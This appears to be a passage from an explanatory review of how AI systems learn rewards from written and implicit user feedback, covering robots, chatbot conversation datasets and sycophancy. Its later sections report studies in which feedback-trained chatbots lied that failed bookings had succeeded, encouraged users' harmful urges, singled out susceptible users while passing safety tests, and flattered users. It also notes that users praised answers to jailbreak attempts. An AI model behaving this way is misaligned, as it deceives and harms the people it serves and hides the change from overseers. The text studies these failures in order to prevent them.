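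All three of these studies used language models to write the critiques, but they still used a number to decide whether a revision counted as an improvement. That number came from an answer key, a judge's score or a customer's recorded choice. The owner of a cleaning robot has no answer key to give it, and the reward model is supposed to provide the score for how well a revised trip matches the owner's wishes.

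### Agents that cannot read

Most of these methods need an agent that already understands language. A feedback-conditional policy has to connect "Correct and clear" with the contents of an answer, and a model that learns from revisions must be able to follow a critique. The agents in the gridworld and cube-fetching studies could do neither, because their policies came from tables of numbers. Luo and colleagues themselves say that converting feedback into scores was historically necessary for robots and games.

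Robots can still benefit from written feedback if another model reads it. *D&A* (2026) describes a system that watches a robot and produces both a progress score and a written account of what went wrong. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the score as its reward. The written account goes to a planner that writes the robot's instructions as code and can change its plan before the next attempt.

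Language can also help train a robot's policy that takes no text as input. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains a language model to produce descriptive labels for a robot's states and actions, then freezes the model and uses its labels as an extra training signal while a policy learns to copy expert movements. One of the policies is a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise. For comparison, the researchers built versions that use a single predicted reward, and they note that these lose the distinctions between behaviours that the labels preserve.

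The policy can also take the feedback directly as text. Tayal and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained decision transformers, networks that predict an agent's next action from its earlier ones, to take feedback as an input. This applies the idea of a feedback-conditional policy to agents that are not general-purpose language models. Such a network would still have to learn how the words relate to its actions, which requires many attempts with comments attached, and a robot new to a home would not yet have any comments from its owner.

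### Can anyone check what the agent has learned?

If the kitchen remark becomes a weight of −4, an engineer can find that weight, see that it is too strong and change it to −2. A replacement robot with a different body could use the same weights and plan its own routes. When a language model trains directly on the remark, the effect is spread over billions of internal numbers. Even if the remark is kept in a log, the log doesn't show what the model learned from it.

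A separate reward also makes it easier to combine what several people want. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that can reach a large cheese by one route past a small blue cheese or another past a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones, while combining the goals before planning produces a route that collects all three. Similarly, two members of a household could combine their reward functions, whereas averaging the policies they taught might please neither.

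Mistakes are also easier to undo in an explicit reward. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. If a visitor's mistaken remark became an entry in a reward function, the owner could delete it. If the remark had been used to update the model directly, engineers would have to retrain the model from an earlier version or give it enough new feedback to outweigh the mistake.

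But not every explicit reward is easy to understand. A neural reward model can be tested and reused, but it can't be read like a list of feature weights. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues that maximising reward destroys interpretability. It recommends giving agents explicit goals and constraints instead.

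A readable reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves as its designers intended. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes systems that use written critiques to catch policies that earn a high reward while violating the original instruction. The critiques come from a person or a model that can interpret images, and people check only some of the tasks.

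Designers can keep feedback both as words and as a number. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's critiques to train a generative reward model that judges an answer and writes an assessment. People can dispute the assessment, and other agents can train with the reward model.

Asking for predicted criticism may be another partial way to check a model that learned directly from words. An owner could ask the model what criticism the robot would get for recharging in the kitchen. An answer such as "You don't want me there while you're cooking" would reveal a condition that a weight of −4 leaves out. But a model can predict a complaint without avoiding the behaviour, so the owner would still need to see where the robot goes at dinner time.

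## What is learned when the feedback comes from ordinary chatbot users?

Most chatbot users are not trying to teach the chatbot. Someone who asks for a recipe and then types "shorter, please" is making a new request, but the message also shows that the first answer was too long. Such signs of approval or disapproval are called implicit feedback, because the user did not offer them as a rating. Chatbot companies have enormous numbers of these conversations, and using a language model to read them costs far less than paying people to do it.

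### Turning replies into labels

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' replies into approval and four kinds of complaint:

- Approval: the user thanks or praises the model.
- Rephrasing: the user asks for the same thing again in different words.
- Correction: the user objects and explains what to change, as in "No, I wanted...".
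- Rejection: the user objects without explaining, as in "That's incorrect".
- Request for clarification: the user asks for something the answer should have included, or asks whether it is right.

One of the researchers searched for feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Of 223 usable conversations, 77 contained feedback. Only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback were approval. The researchers point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings little benefit.

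They then had Mixtral, a freely available language model, do the same job. They gave it a whole conversation and the five definitions, and asked it to quote the exact words of any feedback and name the category. A script threw out quotations that did not appear in the user's messages. Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotation. It often chose the wrong kind of complaint, but it never confused complaints with praise.

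The definitions were essential. When Mixtral was prompted only to find passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, and none matched the human annotation. Many were the user's original requests. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence did not help, because it gave over 96% of its answers the highest rating.

The method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the full collection, with roughly 15 complaints for every expression of approval. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, on about 8,400 answers that users had approved of. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's 78% of the time. But it also preferred the answers of a model fine-tuned on the same number of random conversations 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from learning how to chat and not from the users' approval.

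### Finding feedback in whole conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the labelling more thoroughly. They labelled every user message after the first in 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, whose users had received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and praise was again rare.

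Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also had to separate praise from complaints, and 0.60 on the exact category. People can therefore do this task fairly consistently.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it read whole conversations, 61.1% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 35.9% of all the feedback. On excerpts with just two user messages, those figures were 100% and 69.2%. About 67% of the messages in the whole-conversation test contained feedback, so a program that marked every message would have been right more often and missed nothing.

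The paper's accuracy figures for its two tests on whole conversations cannot be compared, because the tests appear to have used different mixtures of messages. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.6% at separating feedback from other messages, but 55.4% at choosing between praise, complaint and no feedback. It could not have scored higher on the second task with the same messages, because every correct answer to that task is also a correct answer to the first. The detailed results imply that about a third of the messages contained no feedback in the first test, compared with about three-quarters in the second.

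In the second test, GPT-4o-mini was right about only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise and 30% of those it labelled as complaints. Most rewards based on these labels would be wrong.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The closest test of newer models is on a related problem. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) collects conversations in which a new request conflicts with an earlier one, but the user doesn't point this out. For example, someone planning a trip with a partner and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

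The researchers told 16 models what to look for, and the models recognised 25% of the conflicts on average. Kimi K2.6 found 53%, Claude Opus 4.8 found 40% and GPT-5.5 found 12%. The models usually treated the new request as a normal continuation. The percentages don't apply to feedback, because these conflicts are not complaints about an answer, but both tasks require comparing a message with what came before it. A much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained for the task outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, so a lack of suitable training may partly explain the difficulty.

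### Training on complaints

To test whether a model can learn from the content of these complaints, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the users' original requests. In one version, they gave it only the request. In the other, they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 of the new answers.

For comparison, they trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. They also tried KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without rewriting them. The table shows the results with WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

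| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as rewards (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

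Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but the worst of the three rewriting methods on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and did not depend on feedback.

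Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who developed the original labelling method, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is hard to use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they had two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw them and 70% when it did not. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, resolved 53% and 26%.

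The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which revision was better and chose the one that solved the problem in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers argue that automatic evaluation understates the value of feedback because a judge often misses the same faults that a model cannot find without help.

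This objection is plausible, but a language model also decided whether each complaint had been resolved. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on answers where the researchers had inserted known errors, and complaints also helped on those answers. The researchers also revised existing answers and did not train a model on the results.

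About half of the complaints in real conversations were unsuitable for general training because they expressed one person's preference. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. That helps the chatbot answer this user, but training on it might lead the chatbot to give everyone vegan recipes.

### Learning directly from the next message

Some newer methods use the whole conversation without first sorting it into categories. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model was to write each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

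A = log π(word | x, o) − log π(word | x)

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the answer. Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives "Yes, water is wet" and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the word "water" from 0.6 to 0.1, A is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. If the user had changed the subject, the probabilities would hardly change, so the model would learn almost nothing.

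The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback. Its scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five benchmarks. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised three scores by 0.3 to 1.4 points and slightly lowered the other two. The selected conversations came from *WildFeedback* (2026), which uses the more traditional method of turning feedback into pairs of better and worse answers.

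The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted.

Feedback from live users can produce much larger gains on a task with a clear goal. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2025), people gave a model instructions for solving abstract visual puzzles, and the model learned from their reactions to its earlier attempts. Over thousands of interactions, its task completion rate rose from 31% to 82%. People can see whether the model has followed an instruction, so their reactions are a good guide to its performance.

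Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's own hidden reward function. A designer would want this for a puzzle or a writing style, but it is less clearly desirable when users react well to answers that harm them or other people.

### Praise for harmful answers

Liu and colleagues compared the requests that came before praise, before complaints and at random points in the conversations. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. Reading them, the researchers found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised answers followed attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to ignore its safety training. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

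The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the praised answers often followed clear and demanding requests that the model had handled well, so most praise is not necessarily suspect. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people test and compare models, so it probably contains more jailbreaking than everyday use does.

If a user writes "great answer" after a successful jailbreak, an interpreter that labels the comment as approval is correct, because the user was pleased. The resulting reward still makes the model more likely to comply next time. This problem is separate from the errors that language models make when they interpret feedback.

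This was one reason Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. Complaints could have had the opposite fault if many users had complained because the model refused harmful requests. But refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every group, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### When a model trains to win approval

A model trained repeatedly on users' approval can start influencing the users as well as complying with their bad requests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. They had other language models play the users and rate Llama's answers, and trained it on the ratings over several rounds.

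In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage such urges.

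The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

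Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose settings in which they expected trouble, so the experiments do not show how often this would happen in practice. The models are also old by now. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and attribute it to the feedback rather than the training method.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

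According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first post on the episode, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

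A thumbs-up needs no interpretation, so misread remarks cannot explain what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why training can magnify a slight preference for agreement. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. If training works ideally, the probability of an answer y to a request x becomes:

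π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and agreement earns one point more than correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or about 40% of the time. With β = 3, it agrees 83% of the time, although the users' preference is the same as before.

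The same formula would make agreement rarer if correction earned the higher reward, because training reinforces whichever kind of answer tends to earn more. A model that never agreed with the mistake would not start to, since there would be no such answers to reinforce. In the researchers' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

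### Approval and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

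The researchers also examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was far lower when there were signs that users had already adopted value judgements or taken actions that were not truly their own. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

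Users rated whole conversations, so we cannot tell from the data which answers they liked. Some may sincerely want to leave decisions to a chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the pattern suggests that people can approve of a conversation at the time and see it differently once the consequences are clear.

### Why a better interpreter is not enough

A reward learned from conversation can be wrong because the program was wrong about whether the user approved, or because the user approved of something that was bad for them or others. A more accurate program reduces only the first kind of error.

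A more accurate interpreter can do more damage when users praise harmful behavior. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot therapist and 20 of them praise it for encouraging a relapse. An interpreter that labels 60% of those 20 remarks correctly produces 12 positive labels and 8 negative ones, a net reward of 4 for the encouragement. A perfect interpreter produces a net reward of 20, which is five times as large.

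A capable language model could detect that the praised answer was dangerous and discard the praise. Doing so would enforce a safety limit the designers chose, like a rule against rewarding collisions, rather than interpret the user's meaning more accurately.

### Later feedback, outside standards and filtering

One possible remedy is to ask people again later. For example, a chatbot could ask a user two weeks after an argument whether they were glad they sent the message it wrote. Sharma and colleagues found lower ratings after people had acted, which suggests that the later answers would sometimes differ from the first reaction. But none of these studies tested delayed feedback as a training method. Many users would not reply, and it would be harder to work out which of the chatbot's responses had caused a good or bad outcome.

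Delaying feedback briefly could also make the problem worse. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice and then continued the conversation. They enjoyed the experience at first, so the model learned to leave out the risks and encourage them to try it. Feedback would have to come after the harm had become apparent.

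Designers can also add rewards that do not depend on whether the user is pleased. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing during training. Their method requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false, so it is easier to apply to factual errors than to questions with no known correct answer, such as whether someone is right to leave their partner.

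OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in trials like the model. For their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding a set of principles to the prompt that the model uses to interpret the user's next message.

Filtering removes suspicious feedback before training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model discard complaints that did not apply to all users, and a person agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. Filtering out praise for harmful answers is harder, because a model in training can adapt to the filter. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether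 they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did not solve the problem either. Even when these examples made up to three-quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful. Its scores on standard safety tests improved, however, so developers who relied on them would have believed that adding the examples had worked.

### Consent and privacy

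People who type "thanks, that's perfect" may not expect their words to change how a chatbot responds to other people. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but some risks remain. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on personal conversations could leak private information and amplify biases, and they ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance wherever companies collect conversations for training. They add that their method, like other reward learners, cannot tell sincere feedback from an attempt to teach unsafe behaviour.
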